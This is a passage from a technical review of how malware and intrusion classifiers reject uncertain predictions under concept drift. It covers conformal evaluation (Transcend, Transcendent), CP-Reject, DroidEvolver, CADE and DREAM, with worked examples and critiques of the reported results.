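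Rejecting a classifier's verdict can be less of a burden when it leads to a milder response. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a website that looks for fake accounts. If the classifier confidently identifies an account as fake, the owner has to submit proof of identity. If the system rejects the verdict, the owner only has to solve a CAPTCHA (a short puzzle meant to be hard for programs) at the next login.

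If such a check cost only 0.01, Chow's rule would reject everything with a confidence below 99%. In the malware example before drift, it would reject 20% of apps and make fewer than one error per 1,000. This calculation assumes that the check is always right, but some fake accounts will pass a CAPTCHA. An easy check has a lower c but may have a higher r.

### Early evidence from adaptive classifiers

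*Mitigating Concept Drift via Rejection* (Göpfert, Hammer and Wersing, 2018) was among the first papers to test rejection on drifting data. It added rejection to classifiers that keep learning as data arrive. One of these, SAM-kNN, stores recent examples in a short-term memory and a condensed version of older ones in a long-term memory. It classifies an input by a vote among the nearest stored examples, weighting each by 1/d, where d is its distance from the input. Its certainty is the winning class's share of the total weight. If two neighbours at distance 1 belong to the winning class and one at distance 2 does not, the certainty is 2 / 2.5, or 0.8.

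In a comparison of SAM-kNN with an adaptive random forest and two simpler nearest-neighbour methods on five real and seven artificial data sets, rejecting the least certain 10% of inputs raised accuracy by an average of 3.19%. Rejecting 20% raised it by an average of 5.64%, with improvements ranging from 1.17% to 10.07%.

If these figures are percentage points, the error rate among the rejected 10% was about 29 points higher than the overall error rate. Rejecting those cases would then have reduced the average loss for any c up to at least 0.29.

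Rejection also helped when accuracy dropped. On a data set of images of outdoor objects, SAM-kNN's accuracy fell sharply for about 500 inputs. With a fixed certainty threshold, it rejected a larger share of inputs during that period, and its accuracy on the inputs it accepted barely fell.

In a separate test, two classes moved towards each other, overlapped and then separated on opposite sides. A perceptron, which learns a straight boundary, adapted well to the change but gained almost nothing from rejection. A nearest-neighbour classifier rejected more inputs while the classes overlapped, and its accuracy improved.

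These results are only indirect evidence about a classifier that never changes. The classifiers in the study received the correct label after every prediction, so their certainty reflected recent data. The researchers also set the thresholds so that the classifiers would accept 80% or 90% of each data set, which requires knowing the certainty scores of the whole stream in advance.

SAM-kNN's certainty also does not indicate whether an input is novel. If every neighbour in the example were 100 times as far away, the certainty would still be 0.8. If all the neighbours belonged to one class, it would be 1 at any distance. Göpfert and colleagues found that many inputs received this maximum, so no threshold could reject the errors among them. They suggest using absolute distances instead, which would give a low certainty to inputs far from all the stored examples.

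## Rejecting inputs by conformal evaluation

Conformal evaluation ranks an input's score among the scores of known examples of the predicted class, rather than using the score directly. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for malware classifiers, in a system of the same name. Barbero and colleagues later explained the method's theory and built a faster successor, Transcendent. Both systems leave the classifier unchanged and only accept or reject its labels.

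### From a score to a p-value

The method needs a nonconformity measure, a function A(B, z) that scores how different a new example z is from a collection B of earlier examples. A simple choice is the distance from z to the average of B. Barbero and colleagues use the negative of the distance to the classifier's boundary for a support vector machine such as Drebin, so an app close to the boundary gets a high score and counts as unusual.

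The system sets aside some labelled examples, called calibration examples, for comparison. It processes a new app z* in four steps:

1. The classifier assigns the app a class, ŷ.
2. The system takes the calibration examples of class ŷ as the collection B and computes the new app's score, α* = A(B, z*).
3. It computes a score for each example in B in the same way, comparing it with the rest of B.
4. It computes the p-value, which is the share of those scores that are at least as high as α*:

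p = (number of examples in B with a score ≥ α*) / (number of examples in B)

If 30 of 1,000 calibration examples fit the class no better than the new app does, the p-value is 0.03. The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it.

### Credibility and confidence

The p-values come from conformal prediction, which uses them to choose labels itself. A conformal predictor computes a p-value for every possible label and outputs the set of labels whose p-values exceed a chosen level ε. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) shows that if the examples are exchangeable, this set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. Barbero and colleagues mistakenly write that the probability is "no more than" 1 − ε, which reverses the guarantee. A predictor that always output an empty set would satisfy their version.

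Shafer and Vovk give an example with 25 iris flowers from two species, *setosa* and *versicolor*. The task is to predict the last flower's species from its sepal length, which is the longest in the sample. One nonconformity measure gives a p-value of 0.32 for *versicolor* and 0.08 for *setosa*. With ε = 0.05, the prediction set contains both species. With ε = 0.1, it contains only *versicolor*, which is correct. With ε = 1/3, it is empty.

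Credibility is the largest p-value, here 32%, and confidence is one minus the second largest, here 92%. Conformal evaluation changes these definitions slightly because the classifier has already chosen a label. Credibility becomes the p-value of the chosen class, and confidence becomes one minus the largest p-value among the other classes. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, a doctoral thesis that describes Transcend in detail, distinguishes four combinations:

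| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High credibility | The input fits only the chosen class | The input fits several classes |
| Low credibility | The input fits no known class well | The input fits another class better |

The two methods also count slightly differently. Shafer and Vovk include the new example in the count, so their p-value is never zero, and their guarantee depends on this. Among eleven exchangeable examples, the newest is the most unusual one time in eleven, and the formula in step 4 would then give it a p-value of 0 rather than 1/11. With thousands of calibration examples, the difference is negligible.

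### Why low credibility is a warning

If the examples are exchangeable and every input belongs to a known class, the p-value of the true class is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. When every known class has a p-value of 0.05 or less, the true class does too, so either the input is among the most unusual 5% or one of the assumptions is false. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give the example of a classifier that has learned only digits and receives an image of a letter, which belongs to no known class.

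They also describe a support vector machine that misclassified a 6 as a 4 in a set of handwritten digits collected by the US Postal Service. The prediction had a confidence of 98.9%, because all the other digits fitted badly, but a credibility of only 1.4%, because 4 fitted badly too.

Shafer and Vovk used the same digits to test what happens when exchangeability fails. The last 2,007 of the 9,298 images differ systematically from the earlier ones. A conformal predictor with ε = 0.05 erred on 5% of the earlier images and 8% of the later ones. The share of images for which every digit had a p-value of 0.05 or less rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. After they shuffled all the images, which makes the order exchangeable, this share was 4.0% in the last 2,007.

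However, a low p-value is not the probability that an input is ordinary. Barbero and colleagues confuse the two when they interpret low credibility as a high probability that an example has drifted. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 apps have drifted and all ten have a credibility below 0.05. About 50 of the other 990 apps will also fall below 0.05 by chance, so only 10 of the roughly 60 apps with low credibility have drifted.

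In conformal evaluation, low credibility can also mean that the classifier chose the wrong class for an ordinary input, which is still a good reason to reject the label.

### The measure determines which drift is visible

In the two-class malware example, harmless apps score around 0, malicious apps score around 4, and the boundary is at 2. The table gives the credibility of three inputs under two nonconformity measures, assuming a very large calibration set from before the drift.

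| Score | Classifier's label | Credibility, by distance from the boundary | Credibility, by distance from the class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Malicious | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1 | Harmless | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 10 | Malicious | almost 1 | 0.000000002 |

The app with a score of 2.2 is 0.2 from the boundary. About 2% of malicious calibration apps are at least as close, with scores between 1.8 and 2.2. The app is also 1.8 from the malware mean, and about 7% of malicious apps are at least that far from it, with scores below 2.2 or above 5.8.

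With a threshold of 0.1 for both classes, both measures lead to a rejection of the app at 2.2, but only the distance from the class mean leads to a rejection of the app at 10. The distance from the boundary makes that app look like an excellent example of malware, because it is farther from the boundary than almost all known malware. The classifier's own probabilities lead to the same mistake.

Neither measure flags the app with a score of 1, because many harmless apps have similar scores. Both would therefore miss malware whose scores drift close to 1, as some do when the mean malware score falls to 2.5.

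Each measure is better for one kind of drift. At a threshold of 0.1, both reject about a tenth of apps before drift. After the malware's scores have moved to 2.5, the system still accepts 11% of the malware as harmless if it uses the distance from the boundary, and 20% if it uses the distance from the mean. For a new class with scores around 10, the system rejects almost everything using the distance from the mean but almost nothing using the distance from the boundary.

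The iris example shows the same pattern. Shafer and Vovk tried three measures on the last flower, and *versicolor* was the best fit under each. But the credibility of that prediction was 32% by distance to the nearest flowers, 8% by distance to the species average and 100% by a measure similar to a support vector machine's. The flower's long sepal puts it far from the average but clearly on the *versicolor* side of the boundary. All three measures satisfy the guarantee of conformal prediction, so the guarantee can't be used to choose among them.

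### A threshold for each class

The system accepts a label if its credibility is at least τ_ŷ, a threshold specific to the predicted class. To set the thresholds, it treats the calibration examples as new, computes the credibility of each predicted label and checks whether the label is correct. With good thresholds, the system rejects most wrong labels and accepts most correct ones.

If nothing changes after calibration, a credibility threshold of 0.1 rejects about 10% of a class, because the credibilities of its members are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A higher rate suggests that the class has drifted. Barbero and colleagues therefore recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a signal to retrain.

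In Transcend, as Jordaney describes it, the analyst specifies either the desired performance or the share of inputs to accept. The system then tries a grid of threshold combinations and chooses the one that does best on the other criterion. This search becomes impractical with many classes. With 100 candidate values per threshold, two classes require 10,000 trials and eight malware families require 10¹⁶.

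Transcendent draws random combinations instead. In the main experiments, it searched for the highest F1 on accepted calibration apps while rejecting less than 15% of apps. It stopped after 100,000 draws, or earlier if 3,000 draws in a row brought no improvement.

Barbero and colleagues compared 10,000 random draws with a grid of 1,317,520 combinations and found no significant difference, as both had an F1 of 0.99. But their error counts fit the size of the data set only if harmless apps are the "positive" class. If so, the classifier originally missed 3,529 malicious apps. The grid search left 2,187 of these among the accepted apps, considerably fewer than the 3,259 left by the random search.

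### Calibration methods and their cost

Calibration requires scores for examples that the classifier was not trained on, since a classifier usually fits its training data too well. The versions of conformal evaluation differ in how they obtain these scores.

The original Transcend used a transductive conformal evaluator (TCE). For each training example, it trains a classifier on all the others and scores the one left out. The approximate version leaves out a tenth of the examples at a time, so it needs only ten classifiers for calibration. It assumes that leaving out a tenth of the data moves the decision boundary about as little as leaving out one example, which is more plausible for simple linear classifiers than for complex ones.

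An inductive conformal evaluator (ICE) divides the data once, trains a classifier on one part and calibrates on the other. This is fast, but the classifier learns from less data and the result depends on a single random split. A cross-conformal evaluator (CCE) divides the data into ten parts and builds ten ICEs, each calibrated on a different part. The CCE accepts a label if more than half of the ICEs accept it.

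Barbero and colleagues give the following costs for Drebin, which takes about ten minutes to train once.

| Version | Classifiers trained for calibration | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| TCE | one per training example | 1.9 years (estimate) |
| Approximate TCE | 10 | 46 hours |
| ICE | 1 | 11.5 hours |
| CCE | 10 | about 36 hours |

If training time is proportional to the number of examples, doubling the data quadruples the time a TCE takes but only doubles the time the others take. The ten parts of a CCE can run at the same time, so with enough computers it finishes as soon as an ICE. Operators can adjust a CCE after deployment by changing how many of the ten parts must agree. Requiring more agreement leads to more rejections, and when Barbero and colleagues required all ten to agree, the CCE eventually rejected every app.

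The faster versions seem to lose little performance. In a small test on Windows malware, where running a full TCE was feasible, the Area Under Time (AUT) of F1 on accepted files was 0.97 for both the TCE and its approximation, 0.94 for the ICE and 1.00 for the CCE.

### The first test of Transcend

Jordaney reports training Drebin on its original data set of Android apps from 2010 to 2012. The test set was 9,000 apps, half of them malicious, from Marvin, a collection that covers 2010 to 2014.

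| | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps caught | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| Malicious apps missed | 2,890 | 504 |
| Malicious apps rejected | – | 2,386 |
| Harmless apps passed | 4,498 | 4,257 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless apps rejected | – | 241 |

Transcend rejected 29% of the apps, and 91% of the labels it rejected were wrong. Recall on accepted apps rose from 0.36 to 0.76. After Jordaney added the rejected apps to the training data with their true labels, Drebin detected 94% of the malware in another batch from Marvin.

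The thresholds performed worse on the new apps than on the calibration data. Jordaney had required an F1 of at least 0.99 with at least 76% of apps accepted. On Marvin, Transcend accepted 71% of apps, and the F1 for malware among the accepted apps was 0.86.

In a second test, Jordaney trained a classifier on seven families of Windows malware and gave it files from an eighth, Tracur. The classifier assigned most of them to a family called Vundo, and some of its probabilities were above 0.5. But the p-values were close to zero for all seven families.

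Barbero and colleagues criticise the Android test for simulating drift by combining two data sets, Drebin and Marvin. They measured the difference between the training and test malware with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The divergence was 696.66 for Drebin and Marvin, compared with an average of 189.55 in their own data, where drift occurred naturally. Drifted apps were therefore probably easier to recognise in the Android test. Some of the difference may not be due to time, because the two collections overlap in date and different researchers assembled them.

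### Four years of Android apps

For a more realistic test, Barbero and colleagues used 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They trained Drebin and set the thresholds on apps from 2014, then tested on each month of the next four years without updates. Their results are now partly historical, since McFadden and colleagues and others have tested rejection on the same apps and on newer ones. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) notes that Kalný and colleagues still use Transcendent as a baseline.

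The table gives the AUT of F1 over the 48 test months.

| | Approximate TCE | ICE | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apps, no rejection | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Accepted apps, credibility thresholds | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Accepted apps, credibility and confidence thresholds | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Accepted apps, probability thresholds | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Rejected apps, credibility thresholds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
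| Rejected apps, probability thresholds | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

With credibility thresholds, the approximate TCE and the ICE kept the monthly F1 on accepted apps above 0.8 for two years. Adding a confidence threshold helped the ICE considerably but made little difference to the others. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the confidence threshold makes up for some of the information an ICE loses by calibrating on a small part of the data.

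Achieving this performance meant rejecting about 26 apps a day, or 19% of all apps. The rejection rate started near the 15% limit set in calibration and rose each year. When Barbero and colleagues instead chose the thresholds that rejected the fewest apps while keeping F1 above 0.8 in calibration, an ICE rejected less than 10% of apps throughout, but its F1 on accepted apps declined over time.

The results were similar for Windows malware from 2017, where Transcendent handled a sudden one-month rise in drifting files better than probability thresholds did. The malware was probably easier than average to detect, because the researchers counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it. PDF files collected over five weeks in 2012 drifted little, and probability thresholds worked much better on them than on the Android apps, though still not as well as Transcendent.

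### What an F1 of 0 on rejected apps means

F1 is 0 whenever there are no true positives, so an F1 of 0 on rejected apps means only that the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware. The rejected apps could still include any number of harmless ones with correct labels, because F1 ignores true negatives. Barbero and colleagues are therefore wrong to interpret the F1 of 0 as proof that the classifier would have mislabelled every rejected app. In Jordaney's test, F1 on the rejected apps was also 0, although 241 of the rejected labels were correct.

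In the four-year test, correct labels probably made up a much larger share of the rejections. Drebin made about 11 errors a day in Kan and colleagues' test on almost the same apps. Even if Transcendent had rejected all of these errors, about 15 of its 26 daily rejections would have been correct labels. This is only a rough estimate, because the classifiers in the two studies were not identical, and an ICE trains on less data and may make more errors.

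If the search sets a high threshold for "harmless" labels and a threshold near zero for "malicious" ones, the system rejects only apps it labeled "harmless". None of these can be a true positive, so F1 on the rejected apps is 0 however many of the labels are correct.

The approximate TCE and the ICE lost no detections by rejecting apps, because every malicious app they rejected would otherwise have been labelled harmless. This result is useful, but it does not show that the rejections were a good use of analysts' time. That depends mostly on how many harmless apps were rejected despite being correctly labelled.

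### Credibility compared with probability

Credibility thresholds did far better than probability thresholds. With an ICE, rejecting inputs by probability gave a slightly lower F1 than rejecting none. Barbero and colleagues conclude that p-values are worth the extra computation. Jordaney's explanation for the advantage is that an input's p-values can be low for every known class, whereas its probabilities must add up to one over those classes.

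But this argument cannot fully explain the results for Drebin. If the nonconformity measure is the distance from the boundary, credibility rises with that distance within each predicted class. The probability also rises with distance, because the standard method of converting an SVM's distances into probabilities preserves their order, as Jordaney notes. So for any credibility threshold, some probability threshold rejects the same apps, apart from ties. In the two-class example, a credibility threshold of 0.1 rejects scores between 1.26 and 2.74, the same range that Chow's rule rejects with a 95% confidence threshold.

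For an ICE or an approximate TCE, the gap must therefore come mainly from how the researchers chose the thresholds or computed the probabilities. One possible cause is the random search, which draws thresholds evenly between 0 and 1. Credibilities are spread evenly over that range, but with two classes the probability of the predicted class is at least 0.5 and usually close to 1, so few random thresholds fall where they would separate correct labels from wrong ones.

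P-values put the scores of different classes and classifiers on one scale, and they work for classifiers that produce no probabilities. In the Tracur test, a probability of 0.6 has a p-value close to zero if nearly all known members of the family have probabilities above 0.9, even though 0.6 might look acceptable in isolation. To detect an input that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence, however, the system needs a nonconformity measure with information that the classifier's own score lacks, such as the distance from the class mean.

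### CP-Reject and DroidEvolver

Barbero and colleagues also compared Transcendent with two earlier methods, training each on the apps from 2014 and testing it on those from the following two years.

CP-Reject, by Linusson and colleagues, applies conformal prediction directly. It takes a batch of inputs and accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping the expected number of errors below a chosen limit. Barbero and colleagues set it to reject 15% of apps each month. Its F1 was about the same on accepted apps, rejected apps and all apps together, so it did not separate good predictions from bad ones. It did much better on the PDF files, which supports their explanation that drift breaks the exchangeability its error limit depends on.

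In the comparison on Android apps, though, CP-Reject used a random forest and Transcendent used Drebin's support vector machine. Their nonconformity measures also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rejection method.

DroidEvolver is a malware detector that updates itself without human labels. It combines five linear classifiers in a weighted vote. For each classifier, it computes the share of stored apps of the predicted class that score higher than the new app, which is almost the same as a credibility p-value. If the share falls outside a preset range, DroidEvolver treats the app as drifting for that classifier and leaves it out of the vote. The remaining classifiers choose a label, and DroidEvolver trains on this guessed label, called a pseudo-label.

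The updates kept performance stable but mediocre until the last four months of the test, when it deteriorated. Barbero and colleagues blame a feedback loop. If the vote labels a new kind of malware harmless, the update trains the classifiers to label such apps harmless, which makes the mistake more likely to recur.

In every test period, DroidEvolver's drift check rejected more correct predictions than it kept. Barbero and colleagues suspect that its small store of apps did not represent the full range. Transcendent avoids the feedback loop by not training on its own labels, so it depends on people or other systems to label what it rejects.

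## Rejecting inputs by distance in a learned space

In the two-class malware example, distance from the class mean revealed a new class that the classifier's probabilities did not. That distance was easy to measure because each app had a single score. Real apps have thousands of features, and the plain distance between two feature lists is a poor guide to whether the apps belong to the same class. CADE, a system Yang and colleagues presented in 2021, trains a neural network to compute a more useful distance.

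### Why raw distance misleads

Drebin's features are all 0 or 1, so the squared Euclidean distance between two apps is the number of features in which they differ. Many of these features are incidental, such as a web address that only a few apps contact. Suppose two apps share the ten features that define their family, and each has 50 incidental features of its own. They differ in 100 features, so their distance is √100, or 10. An app from a new family, with ten other defining features and 50 incidental features of its own, differs from each of them in 120 features, so its distance is 10.95, less than 10% farther. Two members of the same family with 60 incidental features each would also be 10.95 apart.

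Discarding rare features helps only partly. In their Android experiments, Yang and colleagues kept only the 1,340 of 7,218 features that varied enough to be informative, but new families were still hard to separate from known ones by distance to the nearest family's centre.

### How CADE learns a distance

CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder f compresses an input x into a short list of numbers, z = f(x), and the decoder h tries to rebuild the input from that list, giving x̂ = h(z). For the Android apps, z has only seven numbers. The space of these short lists is the latent space, and CADE measures all its distances there. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

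E‖x − x̂‖² + λ × E[(1 − y_ij) × d_ij² + y_ij × max(0, m − d_ij)²]

where E stands for an average over the training data. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction loss, which is large if the encoder has thrown away information that the decoder needs. The expression in square brackets is the contrastive loss. It applies to pairs of training examples i and j, whose distance in the latent space is d_ij. The label y_ij is 0 if the two belong to the same class and 1 if they do not.

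For a pair from the same class, only d_ij² remains, so training pulls the two together. For a pair from different classes, only max(0, m − d_ij)² remains, so training pushes them apart until their distance reaches m. Yang and colleagues set m to 10 and the weight λ to 0.1. Before weighting by λ, two apps from the same family add 9 to the loss at a distance of 3 and 144 at a distance of 12, while two apps from different families add 49 at a distance of 3 and nothing at 12.

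The encoder therefore learns to ignore features that vary within families and to emphasise those that separate them. But it learns this only from known families, and the loss does not ensure that a new family is mapped far from them. If a new family differs from a known one only in features the encoder ignores, its samples will be mapped among the known family's members. Guldemir and colleagues met a similar problem with FARM, which also uses an autoencoder. When they left the malware family Vobfus out of training, FARM detected it inconsistently because Vobfus behaves like two known families, Fareit and Zbot.

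### From distances to a decision

Some classes form tight groups in the latent space and others are spread out, so CADE scales its distances separately for each class. It averages the latent positions of a class's training examples to find the centroid, measures each example's distance d from that centroid, and takes the median distance, d̃. It then computes the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.4826 × median of |d − d̃|

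The constant makes the MAD equal the standard deviation if the distances follow a normal distribution. Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD hardly changes if a few examples are extreme. A new input at distance d from a class's centroid gets the score |d − d̃| / MAD for that class. CADE flags the input as drifting if it is an outlier for every known class, with all its scores above 3.5.

Suppose families A and B have centroids 10 apart. Five training apps from A lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 from A's centroid, which gives a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.148. Five from B lie 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from B's centroid, which gives a median of 3 and a MAD of 1.48.

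| Distance from A | Distance from B | Score for A | Score for B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 4.4 | Accept |
| 4 | 7 | 20.2 | 2.7 | Accept |
| 4 | 9 | 20.2 | 4.0 | Flag |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.7 | Flag |

The app at distance 4 from A's centroid and 7 from B's passes because B is spread out, even though A's centroid is nearer. The app at distance 0.4 from A's centroid is closer to it than any of A's training apps, yet CADE flags it because the formula treats unusually small distances like unusually large ones.

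Like Transcend, CADE lets the original classifier choose the label. The operator can withhold the label of any input CADE flags. For analysts with limited time, CADE sorts the flagged inputs by distance from the nearest centroid, farthest first.

### Finding hidden families

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious apps from eight Android families. They hid one family at a time from training, split the other families' apps by date into training and test sets, and added the hidden family to the test set. They did the same with 130,702 records of network traffic, hiding each of three kinds of attack in turn. A detection counted as correct if the input came from the hidden class. The table gives averages over the hidden classes. It includes results for ranking inputs by the classifier's softmax probability, which come from a supplement to the paper.

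| Method | Android precision | Android recall | Android F1 | Network F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without contrastive loss | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Transcend, as adapted by Yang and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Classifier's probability | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The contrastive loss clearly matters, since the autoencoder did much worse without it. The comparison with Transcend is less informative because Yang and colleagues based its nonconformity measure on the classifier's probability for each family, so they did not test conformal evaluation with a measure of distance. On the Android apps, their version of Transcend did worse than the probability alone, which came within 0.05 of CADE.

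The network result comes from only three hidden attacks and is sensitive to CADE's settings. When Yang and colleagues reduced λ from 0.1 to 0.01, the average F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, consistent with two perfect results and one complete failure. A developer cannot tune λ on an attack that has not happened yet. The features also included the time of each record, so CADE may have recognised some attacks partly by their date.

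All these F1 scores are also best cases, because Yang and colleagues simulated an analyst who works down the ranked list, and they reported the highest F1 reached at any point. A real analyst would not know where to stop. Because they reported the highest F1, the threshold of 3.5 had little influence on the results, and lowering it to 2 left the Android average at 0.96.

Later tests of CADE gave lower scores. *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2025) repeated the experiment on the same eight families, using a fixed MAD threshold for CADE. CADE's F1 was 0.62 overall and ranged from 0.38 with FakeDoc hidden to 0.87 with DroidKungFu hidden. Flagging every app would have given an average F1 of about 0.53, based on the paper's counts of test apps. The fixed threshold is a likely reason for the drop from 0.96 to 0.62, although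 differences in implementation may also have contributed. In the later FARM study, CADE's F1 on unseen families was 0.77.

Guldemir and colleagues also note that one family can form several clusters. They found two in FakeInstaller, and giving each its own centroid reduced the average distance between an app and its centroid by 26%. With a single centroid between the two clusters, an app far from both could still get an ordinary score, because it could be as close to the centroid as the family's members are. Their system, which uses separate centroids and a different training loss, reached an overall F1 of 0.81.

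New families were unusually common in these experiments. In the repeated test, the hidden family made up 17% to 66% of the test apps. With FakeDoc hidden, a precision and recall of 0.96 would mean finding 127 of the 132 FakeDoc apps and wrongly flagging about five of the 636 others, or 0.8%. If new families made up only 1% of 10,000 apps, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would find 96 of the 100 new apps but wrongly flag 82 others, and its precision would fall to 0.54.

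### A test with 160 unseen families

Yang and colleagues also tested CADE on 20,613 malicious Windows files from the security company Blue Hexagon. They trained it on the largest families from August 2019 to early January 2020 and tested it on files from the following month.

| Families in training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unseen families detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
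| 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

"Unseen" families were absent from CADE's training data, but not necessarily new. Yang and colleagues removed every smaller family from the training period, so some of the 160 may already have been circulating then. The test is good evidence that CADE can recognise many kinds of unfamiliar malware at once, but the decline as the number of known families rose from 5 to 15 is a concern for a system that has to handle hundreds. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to members of known families that had moved farther from their own families' centroids than the unseen families were.

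### Whether an evolved app is a false alarm

These experiments measure how well CADE finds new classes. If CADE flags an evolved member of a known family, that counts as a false alarm, even if the classifier mislabelled it. In the Android test, almost all the classifier's errors were apps from the hidden family, none of which it could label correctly. It labelled 99.8% of the apps from known families correctly, so the test shows little about whether CADE finds errors within known classes. Studies over longer periods have found errors close to class centres.

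When Yang and colleagues hid FakeInstaller, the largest family, an analyst would have had to accept a precision of 82%, or about 200 false alarms, to find all 925 of its apps. Many of the false alarms were apps from GingerMaster and Plankton. Hiding FakeInstaller had moved the split between training and test apps to a date when both families still had few examples, and their later variants looked very different.

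Whether these rejections were false alarms depends on their purpose. The apps had drifted, and Yang and colleagues argue that analysts might want to study them. They would also be useful examples for retraining. But the classifier's accuracy on known families hardly varied with the choice of hidden family, so it probably labelled nearly all of these apps correctly. If the aim is to withhold wrong labels, most of the 200 rejections would have been unnecessary.

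A brief experiment on in-class evolution supports retraining on apps chosen by CADE. In a setup similar to Jordaney's, Yang and colleagues trained a malware detector on Drebin's original data set and tested it on Marvin, where its F1 was 0.70. Retraining with 100 Marvin apps chosen by CADE raised this to 0.91, compared with 0.71 for 100 apps chosen by Transcend. The experiment did not test randomly chosen apps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from CADE's choices and how much from having any labelled Marvin apps. It also did not measure whether the detector had misclassified the chosen apps.

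### Naming the features that make an input distant

For each flagged input, CADE also lists the features that set it apart from the nearest class. It uses the training example closest to that class's centroid as a reference, and searches for a small set of features that, when replaced with the reference's values, bring the flagged input as close as possible to the centroid.

When FakeDoc was held out, one flagged app was nearest to GingerMaster. CADE selected 42 features, many of them related to reading, writing and sending text messages. This fits published analyses of FakeDoc, which secretly subscribes its victims to paid text-message services. Across all the flagged FakeDoc apps, replacing the selected features reduced the average distance from the centroid from 5.36 to 0.07, and 98% of the altered apps were no longer outliers. For one kind of network attack, the distance fell by 80%,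 but only 1.4% of the altered records stopped being outliers.

Such a list can help an analyst name a new family, but it explains the distance in CADE's latent space, not the label the classifier chose.

### DREAM and the classifier's own patterns

He, Lei and colleagues (2024) object in *DREAM* that CADE trains its autoencoder separately from the classifier, so it can miss changes in the patterns the classifier relies on. If one classifier relied mostly on text-message permissions and another on advertising libraries, CADE would give an app the same score for both, even though only one may mislabel it.

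Their system, DREAM, keeps the autoencoder but passes both the original input x and its reconstruction x̂ through the classifier M. If the input is familiar, the two sets of class probabilities should be similar. DREAM measures the mismatch with a reliability loss, summed over the classes i:

L_rel = −Σ_i M(x)_i × ln M(x̂)_i

If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% for both an app and its reconstruction, the loss is 0.33. If only the reconstruction's probabilities change, to 20% and 80%, the loss is 1.47. DREAM uses this loss in training and again when it scores a new input, where it adds a term that grows as the classifier's confidence falls. DREAM needs no training data to score an input, whereas CADE needs its stored centroids.

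DREAM also ties some of the numbers in its latent space to named behaviours, such as remote control, which analysts can correct along with the label. In a test with 20 labelled apps from one Android data set, a classifier retrained this way reached an accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for ordinary retraining.

He et al. repeated the hidden-family test on two Android data sets with three classifiers, each using different features. They measured AUC, here the chance that a random app from the hidden family gets a higher drift score than a random app from a known one. DREAM's average AUC was 15.6% higher than CADE's on one data set and 8.3% higher on the other. The two systems did about equally well with Drebin's features, but CADE's performance fell by up to 26.5% with more complex features, such as the raw sequence of an app's instructions.

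He and colleagues interpret this fall in CADE's performance as a sign that a detector needs information from the classifier. But neither CADE's scores nor the choice of hidden family depends on the classifier, so the fall must come from the features, which CADE's autoencoder evidently compressed less well. DREAM's advantage may still come from using information from the classifier, but the fall in CADE's performance is not evidence of a mismatch between detector and classifier.

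A test on malicious and harmless apps is more relevant to the objection, because He and colleagues counted an app as drifted if the classifier had mislabelled it. The table gives the AUC for detecting these errors.

| Method | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Transcendent | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
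| CADE | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| DREAM | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

On average, CADE detected the classifier's errors no better than the classifier's own probability did, and by 2020 it did no better than chance. But in 2018 it did much better than both the probability and Transcendent, so ignoring the classifier was not always a disadvantage. DREAM did best in every year. He et al. also modified the contrastive part of HCC, the neural network that learns from family labels, so that it trained with the classifier it was monitoring. Its average AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.69, which suggests that DREAM did better at least partly because it uses information from the classifier.

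## Drifted inputs, out-of-distribution inputs and misclassified inputs

The later variants of GingerMaster and Plankton that CADE flagged had drifted and looked unusual, but the classifier had probably labelled nearly all of them correctly. A system that rejects inputs can therefore target three kinds of input: those that have drifted, those that look unlike the training data, and those that the classifier gets wrong. Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, mostly on images, focuses on inputs unlike the training data.

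### Three overlapping sets

An input has drifted if it comes from a part of the distribution that changed after training, such as a new malware family or a new version of an old one. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is strictly one drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution, which would make every drifted input OOD. But a detector receives only the input, not its source, so in practice it flags inputs when the training distribution would rarely produce anything like them. The comparison below uses OOD in this practical sense. An input is misclassified if the classifier gives it the wrong label.

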